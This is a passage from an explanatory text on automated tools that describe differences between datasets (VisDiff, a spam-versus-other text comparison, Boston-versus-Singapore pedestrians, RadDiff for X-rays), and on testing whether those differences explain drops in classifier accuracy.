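Researchers collected ImageNetV2 in 2019 to resemble ImageNet, but models trained on ImageNet are 11% to 14% less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". That may well be true, since many of its pictures date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast. Dunlap and colleagues only conjecture that this difference explains the loss of accuracy.

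VisDiff found that pictures of people interacting with objects were more common among two ResNets' errors, and a ResNet-50 was less accurate on images with people (67.2%) than on images without (70.0%). This gap is too small to explain the whole drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Even if every picture in ImageNetV2 showed a person and none in ImageNet did, accuracy would fall only by the size of this gap, about a quarter of the smallest reported drop.

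Zhong and colleagues (2022) used their system to compare spam with other messages in a collection of texts, and it reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks. They then tested whether links caused a classifier trained on that collection to label messages as spam. The classifier labelled all ten of their own test messages as spam when the messages contained links, and none after they removed the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but changing only the suspected cause gives much stronger evidence than a correlation.

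When nobody can remove the suspected cause, labels can help. Suppose the description is "more patients with chest tubes". A radiologist could label X-rays from the new window with and without tubes, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. If accuracy is 70% with tubes and 90% without, about 60 X-rays of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Sicker patients have more tubes, so their illness might explain the errors instead of the tubes, but the hospital would still know for which patients the model is unreliable.

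None of these studies tested its system on drift in the inputs of a deployed model. Truetsch and colleagues came closest by comparing pedestrians in Boston and Singapore, as a company might before moving its self-driving cars from one city to the other. They confirmed all eight top descriptions using the collection's annotations or public statistics. Five concerned construction sites and their workers, who were more common in Singapore, and another was that people there wear T-shirts. Some of these confirmed differences had AUROCs of only about 0.54. But the researchers didn't measure whether a pedestrian detector does worse on construction workers, so we don't know which of the eight differences would affect the cars' performance.

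The X-rays from Massachusetts General would make a good first test of RadDiff. One could give it the images alone, from before and after March 2020, and see whether it reports the rise in portable and front-to-back X-rays.
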